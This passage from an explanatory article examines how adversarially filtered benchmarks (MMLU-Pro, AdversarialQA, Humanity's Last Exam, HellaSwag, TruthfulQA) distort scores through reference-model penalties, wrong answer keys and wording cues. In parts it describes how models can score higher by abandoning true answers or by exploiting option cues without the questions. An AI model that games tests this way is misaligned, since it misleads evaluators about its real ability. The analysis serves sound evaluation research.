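Li measured the effect in a released benchmark, MMLU-Pro, by matching its questions by their text to the original MMLU. Of the 14,042 original questions, 6,580 had survived. Archived MMLU results existed for five of the eight models on the voting panel. These five did 1.68 points worse on the surviving questions than unrelated models of similar overall accuracy. None of the 53,130 groups of five non-voting models that Li compared them with showed a gap as large. The penalty varied widely between models. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 5.36 points and the smaller Llama 2 lost 2.02, while Yi-6B gained about one.

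On MMLU-Pro's own version of the questions, which has up to ten answer options and is the version people use, the estimate was similar at 1.57 points. But about 14% of the comparison groups showed a gap at least that large, so the evidence for a penalty is weaker on this version.

Li then tested whether the filter changed which of two models scores higher. The five panel members and 70 unrelated models form 2,775 pairs. The order of 261 pairs differed between the surviving questions and the full set, whereas random subsets of the same size changed only 16 to 39. Most of these changes involved weak models. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on the full set scored between 24% and 27% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order there means little. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which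 is within the range for random subsets. This fits Phang and colleagues' explanation that rankings reshuffle as scores approach chance.

Two models can also change order by chance. Li therefore counted a reversal as established only when one model was clearly ahead on the full set and clearly behind on the surviving questions, after correcting for the number of pairs. Li found no such reversal among the panel members and the unrelated models. BigCodeBench-Hard, which keeps 148 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, showed none either, and pairs of models changed order about as often on it as on random subsets of the same size. A filter can therefore lower its reference models' scores by a few points and still leave the ranking of other models intact.

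The result was different for models that other developers had made by training the panel members further. When Li added 79 of these descendants, there were 36 reversals among 11,781 pairs. In every case, the model that fell behind descended from one of the two Llama 2 models, which together had held half of the panel's votes.

The surviving questions are harder than average, which could explain part of this. Li therefore also drew random subsets matched for subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the right answer. Li compared 770 pairs, each made up of a descendant of the smaller Llama 2 and an unrelated model. The two models changed order in 315 of these pairs on the surviving questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the matched subsets. Li cannot attribute the whole excess to the panel, because people also reviewed and removed questions after the vote, and the release doesn't show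 which ones.

Li's work proves the first claim and gives a range of effect sizes, but it complicates the second. If almost any change raises a reference model's score, models derived from it should have gained from their extra training. Perhaps they did, but they remained at a disadvantage against unrelated models. Selecting test items from the reference model's mistakes can make a fine-tuned copy look better than the reference model but worse than an unrelated one.

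### Retraining with a new random seed

AdversarialQA provides the most direct test of the second claim. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write questions that could be answered with a phrase from a short passage. A question counted as a success if the model's answer overlapped too little with the correct phrase. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three reference models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. All three had been trained on SQuAD, a standard set of such questions that people wrote without a model involved.

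They then retrained each reference model ten times on the same SQuAD data with the same method, changing only the random seed, which should not make a model better at reading. The table's third column gives the retrained copies' average score on the test questions written against the original model. The fourth column gives the score after training on SQuAD plus 10,000 of the questions written against that model. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the right phrase exactly.

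| Reference model | Original | New seed only | Extra training on such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| BERT | 0.0% | 18.9% | 43.7% |
| RoBERTa | 0.0% | 16.1% | 34.7% |

A change with no purpose therefore raised scores by 12 to 19 points. Changing answers at random would have gained almost nothing on open questions like these, so the copies' new answers must have been sensible, as were those of the compressed models that Dutta and colleagues examined.

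Bartolo and colleagues treat these scores as a baseline for judging later results. For BiDAF, the new seed accounts for about four fifths of the rise from 0% to 14.4% after extra training, so a reader who saw only that rise would greatly overestimate the effect of the training. For BERT and RoBERTa, the new seed accounts for a little under half of the rise. In another set of runs, BERT trained on SQuAD alone averaged 24.4%, which would raise the seed's share for BERT to 56%. The share is smaller when the extra training works better. When BERT trained on the questions written against all three models, it reached 52.1%, and the share that a new seed could explain fell to between a third and a half.

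The rest of the gain appears to be real learning. Extra training on questions written against BERT also raised BERT's score on questions written against RoBERTa from 17.3% to 34.7%, although those questions were not based on BERT's mistakes. Its score on ordinary SQuAD questions barely changed. So for a reference model and its retrained copies, the second claim holds and the effect is large. The third claim holds for BiDAF, is borderline for BERT and RoBERTa after modest training, and fails once the training is good enough.

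### From one version to the next

Developers rarely release a model that differs from the last one only in its random seed. Cacioli ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ten times on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The models form two ordinary updates, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen.

To separate lasting changes from luck, Cacioli used a measure from clinical psychology for judging whether a patient has really improved. It divides the change in a question's success rate by the error expected from repeated measurement. For Llama, 11.0% of the 2,000 questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. For Qwen, 15.3% improved and 12.7% got worse. The overall gains were small because much larger changes in both directions mostly cancelled out.

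Cacioli then grouped the questions by how well the older model had done, leaving out those on which both versions were always right or always wrong. Among 454 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved in Llama 3.1 and none got worse. Among 187 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. For Qwen, 83% of 273 low-scoring questions changed reliably, all for the better, and 81% of 218 high-scoring ones changed, mostly for the worse. A benchmark made of only the low-scoring questions would have shown the gains and missed nearly all the losses.

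This pattern is partly a result of the grouping, because a question that starts near 0% has almost no room to fall. The exclusions strengthen the effect, because a question that the older model always got wrong stayed in the analysis only if the newer model sometimes got it right. By Cacioli's counts, 382 of the 952 remaining Llama questions started at 0% or 100% and so could move in only one direction. The absence of losses in the low group is therefore nearly guaranteed by how the group was defined, and the number of gains is more informative.

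Cacioli accepts that regression to the mean explains much of the contrast between low and high groups but gives two reasons why it cannot explain all of it. First, the changes differed by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at economics, law and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three. Regression to the mean does not depend on subject, so by itself it should have produced the same pattern in both families. Second, Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random 1,000 times to see how many reliable changes would appear by chance. Both families had more improvements than chance would produce, but only Llama had more deteriorations, so Qwen's losses could be noise.

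*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered 900 questions on graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following precise instructions, 50 times per question. All nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses, and randomly shuffling the labels produced almost no false alarms. The largest overall improvement was in mathematics, where GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 but did reliably worse on 6% of the problems.

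In two of the comparisons, a decline in accuracy could look like an improvement. Accuracy on the 300 instruction-following items fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per item at random, Sol passed 25 items that GPT-5.5 had failed and failed 47 that it had passed. GPT-5.5 failed about 106 of the 300 on average. On a benchmark made from those failures, GPT-5.5 would have scored zero and Sol about 24%. The same calculation for the 100 mathematics problems gives Sol a score of about 13%, although accuracy on those problems fell by 4.1 points.

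Some of these apparent gains come from chance variation in a single answer. Across all nine comparisons, 221 items went from wrong to right in this way. The newer model had reliably improved on 120 of them and had reliably got worse on 10. The decline in instruction following was also narrow, since it almost vanished under a scoring rule that allows small formatting errors.

The two studies of updates support the second claim less strongly than the seed experiment does. An update that lowers overall accuracy can still raise the score on the old model's failures. But developers intended these updates as improvements, and some of the gains were real, so the results cannot show how much an irrelevant change of the same size would have raised the score.

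## Which questions are left after filtering?

The formulas for gains and losses assumed that every item's answer key, the answer the benchmark counts as right, is correct. Real collections contain some wrong keys, and a filter tends to keep them because it keeps any item on which the model's answer differs from the key. The resulting benchmark mixes hard items, which the model got wrong, with items that have a wrong key and ambiguous items, on which the model's answer and the key are different but both defensible. The model may have made no mistake on the last two kinds. As an example of an ambiguous item, Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most speakers of American English would say no, but pedants and regulators have argued for yes.

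### What a wrong key does

Suppose that a pool of 1,000 yes-or-no items has wrong keys on 3% of them, and that the reference model gives the true answer 90% of the time. On the 970 items with correct keys, it makes 97 mistakes, and the filter keeps all of these. On the 30 items with wrong keys, it gives the true answer 27 times and is marked wrong each time, so the filter keeps those items too. On the other three, its mistake matches the wrong key, so the filter drops them. The benchmark therefore has 124 items, of which 97 are real failures and 27 are key errors. About 22% of its items have a wrong key, up from 3% in the pool.

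In general, if *w* is the share of wrong keys in the pool and *t* is how often the model gives the true answer, then

share of the benchmark with wrong keys = *wt* / (*wt* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *t*))

With 3% wrong keys in the pool, the share rises steeply as the reference model improves.

| Reference model truly right | Real failures kept (share of pool) | Key errors kept (share of pool) | Benchmark items with a wrong key |
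|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 80% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 90% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 22% |
| 97% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 50% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 75% |

Once the model makes mistakes as rarely as the people who wrote the answer keys, half the questions in the benchmark have wrong keys. This assumes that the model is equally accurate on questions with correct keys and questions with wrong ones. If the wrong keys are mostly on difficult questions, the model will also be wrong more often on those questions, and the share of wrong keys in the benchmark will be lower.

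A perfect model would score only 78% on the benchmark built with the 90% model, because it would give the true answer on the 27 items with wrong keys. A model that reversed every answer of the reference model would score 100%. A model can earn the last 22 points only by giving false answers, which is especially awkward in a test of truthfulness. Further training that turned ten of those 27 true answers into false ones would raise the score by 8 points.

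When items have many possible answers, wrong keys mainly lower the highest score that an honest model can reach. Almost every item with a wrong key survives the filter, because it is removed only if the reference model makes the same mistake as the key writer. A model gains little by abandoning a true answer, since it will rarely choose the particular wrong answer in the key.

Ambiguous items can accumulate even faster. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that 20% of items across several sentence-pair datasets were significantly ambiguous. Suppose a model matches the key on half of such items and on 90% of the rest. From 1,000 items, the filter would keep 100 ambiguous ones and 80 clear failures. Real models may match the key on more than half of the ambiguous items, because they can learn from training data which reading people usually prefer. Still, Phang and colleagues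 saw annotator agreement fall after filtering, as one would expect if ambiguous items were accumulating.

Builders can guard against chance failures by requiring a model to fail several times, and against one model's quirks by requiring several models to fail. Both precautions increase the share of wrong keys among the items kept. If two models are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, both fail on about 10 of the 970 items with correct keys. Both also give the true answer on about 24 of the 30 items with wrong keys, and are marked wrong. The share of wrong keys therefore rises from 22% with one model to 71% with two. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the figure for an actual pair would lie between these two.

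### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* used a strict filter of this kind. Phan and colleagues put each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and put questions without images to o1-mini and o1-preview as well. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The filtering models scored above zero but below 10% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute these nonzero scores to lucky guesses and noise in the models' answers.

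If 3% of the roughly 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and no model had ever given the same wrong answer, about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that survived, or 16%, would have wrong keys. The human reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, so the review was better suited to judging whether a question was clear and worthwhile than to finding a subtle error in its answer.

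Later audits found many errors. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with the published literature. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. Phan and colleagues reply that such audits need several experts per question, and that some questions draw on contributors' own research experience, which the literature may not cover. They also announced HLE-Rolling, an edition they would keep updating.

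The most extensive check is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several leading models attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether to accept it. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to the flawed questions that looked repairable, and Zhai and colleagues settled on final versions of 1,143. They could not resolve the remaining 689, many of them in physics, engineering and the humanities.

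In one question that Zhai and colleagues corrected, a language model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was "not always", because different calculations on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. They changed it to "always", which is what the theory gives. One could also call the question ambiguous, since the original answer reasonably describes real hardware.

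The figure of 1,143 overstates the number of errors that affected scores, because some corrections changed only the worked solution, which benchmark users do not grade. Zhai and colleagues report how much models gained on the whole exam and on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The ratio of these gains implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had such a change. Some of these changes fixed only notation, but in all five subjects that Zhai and colleagues analysed, the most common fault in answers by far was that they were incorrect.

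The corrections raised the accuracy of seven leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 by 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. All seven then did better on these questions than on the whole exam. This fits the calculation above, since a question that passed the filter because of a wrong key need not be especially hard. The models had also been confident in many of the answers that were marked wrong under the old keys. For GPT-5.2, a measure of the mismatch between stated confidence and correctness fell from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. Questions that models fail confidently are therefore a good place to start looking for wrong keys.

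The gains may be somewhat inflated. Zhai and colleagues used the models' attempts to flag questions for checking, so they were more likely to find an error when the models agreed on a different answer than when the models agreed with a wrong answer key. They also work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, one of the seven models. But Qwen3-Max's gains were similar to the other models' gains, and experts made the final decisions.

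Correcting the wrong keys raised every model's score on the whole exam by about 8 to 12 points, but it did not reverse the order of any two models. Most of the questions require an exact answer, so a model gained little by simply changing its answer.

### Wrong answers chosen to fool a model

A filter can also choose the incorrect answers within an item. HellaSwag, a widely used test of common sense from 2019, gives the start of a short text about an everyday activity and asks which of four endings follows. The correct ending comes from the original text, a video caption or an article from the how-to site WikiHow. OpenAI's first GPT model generated the incorrect endings, and HellaSwag's builders used adversarial filtering to choose ones plausible to a language model but nonsensical to people. Human reviewers then checked the items. People answered about 95% correctly, while the best models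 of the time answered less than half correctly.

When wrong endings are selected for plausibility, some of them will be good endings. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label all 10,042 items in the public validation set. Claude judged that 21.1% had another ending as good as the official one, 3.7% had the wrong ending marked as correct and 4.1% had no plausible ending. A model that picks an equally good ending loses the point, and it can gain the point by switching to the official ending without any improvement in common sense. Chizhov and colleagues did not label the endings that the filter had rejected, so their figures do not show how many of these flaws the filter caused.

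These labels come from one model, Claude, and Chizhov and colleagues told it which ending was officially correct. That may have made it more inclined to agree, in which case 3.7% is too low. Even 3.7% would matter a great deal if someone filtered HellaSwag again. The larger of the two Qwen 2.5 models in the study got 92% of the items right. If it gave the true answer on nine tenths of the items with wrong official answers, those items would make up about two fifths of a new benchmark built from its failures.

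Most of the other wrong endings had the opposite defect. Claude judged at least one wrong ending nonsensical in 84.5% of the items. To test whether models needed the question, Chizhov and colleagues showed ten models only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Their accuracy without the question ranged from 32% to 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. Many wrong choices also stayed the same, so memorised answers cannot be the main reason the choices didn't change.

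HellaSwag's wrong endings were difficult for models in 2019, but later models could often rule them out as badly written text. The later models therefore gained points by differing from the old ones in a way that had little to do with everyday reasoning. This gives some support to the claim that a filtered score can measure mostly divergence. However, the later models were also better in general, and the two largest scored more than 20 points higher when they could see the question, so this is not a clean test of the claim.

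Chizhov and colleagues released GoldenSwag, a cleaner subset of 1,525 items. They removed items with faulty language, disputed answers or endings of very different lengths, as well as items that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the question. This last step is itself a panel filter. Eight of the ten models were small, and the small models scored below chance on GoldenSwag without the question. Ovcharov's filter had the same effect on Claude Haiku. This suggests that part of the drop occurred because these models' own answers helped determine which items were removed, and that GoldenSwag may be easier to guess for a model outside the panel.

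### Scoring against the spread of human answers

Bowman and Dahl describe two ways a benchmark can still use ambiguous items. It can accept any answer that trustworthy annotators support, as the reading test SQuAD does, or it can require a model to predict how annotators' answers are distributed.

Scoring models on how well they predict the distribution of annotators' answers would remove much of the reward for departing from the base model. Suppose that 60% of annotators answer yes to an item and 40% answer no, and that the base model gives yes a probability of 95%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the human share, the base model's penalty is 0.35², or about 0.12. A changed model that gives yes a probability of 5% does worse, with a penalty of 0.55², or about 0.30. The base model can improve its score only by moving towards the actual split.

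The disadvantage, which Bowman and Dahl acknowledge, is that each item requires many more human judgments. With five annotators, the estimate of a 60–40 split has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so it is too imprecise to score against. With 100 annotators, the standard error is about 5 points.

This remedy suits questions of interpretation, on which careful people can reasonably disagree. It does not correct a wrong reference answer to a factual question. It would also be a poor fit for TruthfulQA, some of whose reference answers are disputed, because the benchmark covers popular misconceptions, which many people believe. Its builders would have to poll people who know the subject.

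### Skills that drop out of the test

Even if the answer keys are perfect, the remaining items may no longer cover the task. Bowman and Dahl argue that a test of reading comprehension, for example, should cover the full range of skills that reading requires. A clear improvement on such a test should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task. Adversarial filtering works against this coverage because it can remove every item that depends on a skill the reference model has already mastered.

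A reading comprehension test might have 800 questions about dates and 200 about negation, and a reference model might get all the dates right but half the negations wrong. The filtered test would still be called a reading comprehension test, but it would contain only the 100 negation questions the reference model missed. A new model that handles negation perfectly but misreads half the dates would score 100% on it, although it would get only 600 of the original 1,000 questions right, compared with 900 for the reference model.

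Benchmark builders have reason to keep testing what models can already do, because models can lose skills. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, and a model from another developer may never have had the reference model's strengths.

Bowman and Dahl propose using adversarial testing in periodic competitions, where people try to fool each of several systems and the organisers compare how difficult it is to find valid items that each system gets wrong. In the first round of ANLI, about 30% of crowdworkers' attempts fooled BERT. A competition would measure this rate for every entrant, using equally skilled attackers. No system could gain an advantage by making different mistakes from a fixed reference model, because the attackers would look for each system's own mistakes.

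They suggest holding such competitions alongside frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark, which would still include the skills that earlier models had mastered. People must write new items for every system, which takes more work than reusing a fixed set. The results also depend on the attackers, who may know the weaknesses of a familiar model better than those of a new one.

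## What does TruthfulQA show?

TruthfulQA is the best-documented example of a safety benchmark that its builders filtered against one model. Its questions concern popular falsehoods, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans reported in *TruthfulQA* (2021) that larger models generally did worse on it than smaller ones, the opposite of the usual pattern. But they had selected more than half of the questions by testing them on GPT-3, the largest model in the study, so the selection might have produced this result. They also published separate scores for questions they wrote without testing them on GPT-3, so readers can estimate how much the filter mattered.

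### Building the test

Lin and colleagues wanted questions that elicit "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model makes because people often make them in its training text. Some other errors, such as multiplying two large numbers wrongly, happen because the model has not learned its training text well enough, so a larger model should make fewer of them. But a model that repeats a superstition may do so because it has learned the text well, and a larger model might repeat more superstitions. Lin and colleagues call a fall in performance as models grow "inverse scaling".

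The TruthfulQA researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely. They tested each one several times on the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437 filtered questions. After seeing what misled the model, they wrote 380 more without testing them. The full set of 817 questions covers 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories.

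A question could pass this filter even if GPT-3 sometimes answered it correctly, so GPT-3 scored above zero on the filtered questions. The reference model was GPT-3 with a particular prompt. This version of GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, unlike a chat assistant, so Lin and colleagues placed six sample questions with answers before each test question. They also used this text, which they call the QA prompt, for their main results.

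### What counts as truthful

Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. They therefore also score whether an answer is informative, that is, whether it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. When a question has an answer, "I have no comment" gets 1 for truth but only 0.1 for informativeness.

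The graders did not know which model had written each answer. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed truth score, such as 0.9 for "mostly true" and 0.2 for "sometimes true". When calculating the percentage of true answers, any answer with a score of at least 0.5 counts as true, so a nonsensical answer can count as true. For example, the reply "No" to a question about why veins appear blue gets exactly 0.5 for truth, though it gets zero for informativeness.

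A person with internet access answered a sample of 250 questions, and 94% of the answers were true and 87% were both true and informative. For GPT-3 the figures were 20% and 18%. Lin and colleagues tried a "helpful" prompt, which told GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. This raised the share of true answers to 58%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only to 21%, so nearly all of the improvement came from answers that conveyed little or nothing. The truth score alone is therefore nearly binary, like a test of refusals, because it credits any answer that avoids a false claim, even one that says nothing.

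### The penalty on GPT-3

On the full benchmark, average truth scores in the GPT-3 family fell steadily as the models got larger, from 33.0% for the smallest to 20.9% for the largest. The filter could explain part of this fall, because it removed only questions that the largest model answered well. TruthfulQA's creators later said they expected GPT-3 to do worse than models of similar size for this reason.

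Lin and colleagues report average truth scores for all questions and for the unfiltered ones. The scores for the filtered questions in this table were calculated from those averages by subtraction.

| Model | Parameters | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 28.8% | 37.8% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 21.7% | 25.8% |
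| GPT-3 (reference model) | 175 billion | 14.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 32.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 38.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 23.8% | 28.7% |

The reference model, which Lin and colleagues used to choose the filtered questions, scored 14.0 points lower on them than on the unfiltered ones. The other 13 models, which include versions of GPT-2 and the question-answering model UnifiedQA, scored 2.5 points lower on average. The filtered questions were therefore slightly harder for models in general, and about 11 points harder still for the reference model. That extra difficulty lowered its score on the whole benchmark by about 6 points. Of the other 13 models, the three smaller GPT-3 models scored 4.8 points lower on the filtered questions on average, and the models from other families scored 1.9 points lower, but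 that difference could be due to chance.

These figures support the claim that filtering penalises the reference model, on a safety benchmark rather than a test of ability. They may understate the penalty because the unfiltered questions may also be harder for GPT-3 than for other models. Lin and colleagues wrote those questions after learning what misled GPT-3.

On the unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 2.6 points above the next largest, a difference that could be chance with only 380 questions. It scored 9.4 points below the smallest GPT-3, which is unlikely to be chance. The filter may have made the largest GPT-3 look like the least truthful of its family, but it did not create the decline from small models to large ones.

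### Controls, paraphrases and other families

Lin and colleagues also tested whether their questions exploited weaknesses unrelated to popular falsehoods, such as trouble with unusual phrasing. In one test, they changed one to three words in a question so that it no longer touched on a misconception, asking, for example, what happens if you cross paths with a white cat instead of a black one. On these matched controls, larger models were more truthful in all four model families, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models did well, so larger models evidently had no trouble with the form of the questions.

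The controls do little to address the objection about selection, though. Lin and colleagues kept many of the original questions because GPT-3 failed them, but they did not select the controls this way. So GPT-3 would probably have done better on the controls even if its original failures had been arbitrary.

The researchers also used a language model to reword the questions, then edited the results to preserve the meaning. An automatic grader, which agreed with human graders on 90–96% of answers in validation tests, scored the models' replies. The models' scores and ranking were close to those on the original questions. For example, GPT-3's answer under either wording was that a goldfish has a memory of three seconds.

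GPT-3's failures were therefore not mostly accidents of wording. In Li's study of programming tasks, by contrast, about two thirds of the penalty disappeared when models answered a reworded version. But a filter will also select any mistakes that one model makes consistently and other models do not, and paraphrases cannot reveal the part of the penalty that these mistakes cause.

The other model families provide better evidence, because Lin and colleagues did not use them to filter questions. On the unfiltered questions, GPT-J scored 9.7 points below the smallest GPT-Neo. The three GPT-Neo models scored about the same, so nearly all of that drop is between the GPT-Neo models and GPT-J, which was developed separately. The larger GPT-2 scored 3.1 points below the smaller one, and the largest UnifiedQA model scored 4.8 points below the smallest. Lin and colleagues add that an Anthropic model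 showed the same trend on a multiple-choice version of the test, before Anthropic trained it to behave as if prompted to answer honestly.

The families also failed on many of the same questions. Lin and colleagues found that on 83% of the questions, at least two of the four families' largest models gave an informative but false answer. GPT-3's failures were therefore far from unique to it. Some doubt remains, because several of these models learned from similar web text and because knowledge of GPT-3's errors shaped even the unfiltered questions. Scores on the discarded questions would help, but Lin and colleagues do not report them.

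### Why small models scored well

The scoring rule explains more of the inverse scaling than the filter does. Small models often gave answers that were true but uninformative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, which counts as fully truthful, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The first three columns of figures below come from Lin and colleagues, and the last column is the third divided by the second.

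| GPT-3 size | True | Informative | Both | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

When a GPT-3 model gave an informative answer, it was right about a fifth of the time, whatever its size. The larger models made more false statements mainly because they tried to answer more questions. In the GPT-Neo and GPT-J family, informative answers were right 19% of the time for the smallest model and 20% for the largest. For GPT-2, the figures were 18% and 23%.

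The original finding still holds. Informative but false answers rose from 58.5% of all answers for the smallest GPT-3 to 79.4% for the largest, so someone who asked the largest model these questions would have read more falsehoods. But the result gives little reason to think that larger models were more likely to be wrong when they gave an informative answer. A reader who sees only the truth score could easily conclude that they were.

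### Changing the prompt

Lin and colleagues also ran the largest GPT-3 with five other prompts. This roughly tests the claim that almost any change to the reference model raises its score, because the model's answers changed while its parameters stayed the same, and the filter had used only the QA prompt. The table shows how much the average truth score changed from its level under the QA prompt. The figures for the filtered questions are again calculated by subtraction.

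| New prompt | Change on filtered questions | Change on unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | +9.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Opening of a blog post | +18.2 points | +9.6 points |
| Chat between two users | +30.1 points | +20.9 points |
| "Helpful" instructions | +43.4 points | +31.1 points |
| Sample answers from a conspiracy theorist | −4.7 points | −12.7 points |

Every change looks 6 to 13 points better on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. All five comparisons start from the same low score, so they are not independent confirmations. Still, the change in the first row, removing the sample questions, is close to irrelevant because it does nothing to encourage truthfulness. It raised the score about three times as much on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones.

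The filter favours changes to GPT-3, but a change that strongly encourages falsehood can still lower the score. In the last row, imitating a conspiracy theorist lowered it on both sets. This happened because GPT-3 still had some right answers to lose, and because most questions have several false answers, so a model can swap one for another without improving its score.

The share of true answers also rose when the prompt did not ask for truthfulness, by 8.5 points with no prompt and by 27 points with the chat prompt, compared with 38 points for the helpful instructions. On the stricter measure, the share of answers both true and informative, the helpful instructions reached 21.4%, while the blog, chat and empty prompts, none of which mentioned truth, reached between 23.3% and 24.0%. Lin and colleagues did not consider the differences on this measure significant, so they do not show that the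 instructions did harm. But a reader who saw only the rise in true answers would have greatly overestimated what the instructions achieved.

### Clues in the answer options

Many researchers use a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA because people do not have to grade the answers. In the most common version, a model picks the one true answer from a list of otherwise false ones. The multiple-choice form has its own faults, which come from the wording of the options.

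Turner and Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that two simple rules are often enough to find the right option without seeing the question. The first rule is to eliminate any option that, if true, would make another option true. For example, if Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so the first statement cannot be the only right answer in a list that contains both. The second rule is to pick the odd one out. They estimated that using both rules could get about 80% of 256 questions right, compared with 22% for guessing, though they later said that the 80% figure might be slightly too high. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got two thirds right when they had it apply the rules without seeing the questions.

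This fault comes from the reference answers, not the filter. Evans, Chua and Lin explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) that many of these answers are paraphrases of one another because the team wrote them for grading free-text replies, where wide coverage helps. When the answers appear in a list of options, a model can use the paraphrases to identify the correct one. The 2021 results largely avoid the problem because Lin and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and never showed it the options together, but later researchers often showed the whole list.

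Evans and colleagues therefore released a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer, which they chose by hand to express the relevant misconception. Models' scores on the old and new versions correlated closely, and nearly all models scored higher on the new one. Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that models had not been exploiting the longer lists. The correlation supports this, but the higher scores are weaker evidence, because guessing between two options is right half the time.

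The wording of the answers in the two-option version still gives clues to which one is true. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of that wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without the questions or any knowledge of the world, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Removing the two features for negation lowered this to 58.2%. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A model that always picked the option opening with a negation, and chose at random when neither or both did, would therefore score about 59.5%.

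Namjoo and colleagues point out that a denial is often the natural reply to a question about a myth, so some imbalance is hard to avoid. But the imbalance means that the wording of the options can reward models that habitually deny claims, whether or not they know the facts. GPT-3 typically failed by affirming a myth, so the wording and the filter both favour models that contradict what GPT-3 said.

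To remove the clues, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly discarded the question whose pair of answers most reinforced them, then restored any questions that didn't bring the clues back. This left 476 of the 790 questions, and the classifier's accuracy on them fell to 52.2%. When they instead used AFLite, an adversarial filtering method, to keep the same number of questions, the six-feature classifier still reached 58.1%, so adversarial filtering corrects this fault relatively poorly.

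Their cleaning removed 44% of the questions that Lin and colleagues had filtered against GPT-3 and 35% of those they had not. If the filter had created the clues, few of the unfiltered questions should have needed removal. The share might be somewhat higher among the filtered questions because GPT-3 tended to affirm myths, so the filter kept more questions whose true answer is a denial. But each removal depends on the earlier ones, so these percentages are only a rough guide to where the clues are.

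The clues can mislead a system that learns from the benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues built 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation and hedging typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. They trained nine classifiers to tell true answers from false ones, each using a different language model's representations of the answers. After training on all of TruthfulQA, a classifier based on Llama 3.2 got 26.7% of the new pairs right, well below the 50% expected from guessing. After training on the cleaned set, it got 45.0%. Five of the nine classifiers improved by more than chance would explain. On another 131 pairs written without regard to negation and hedging, cleaning made no clear difference to any of the nine.

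### How much the clues matter to a model

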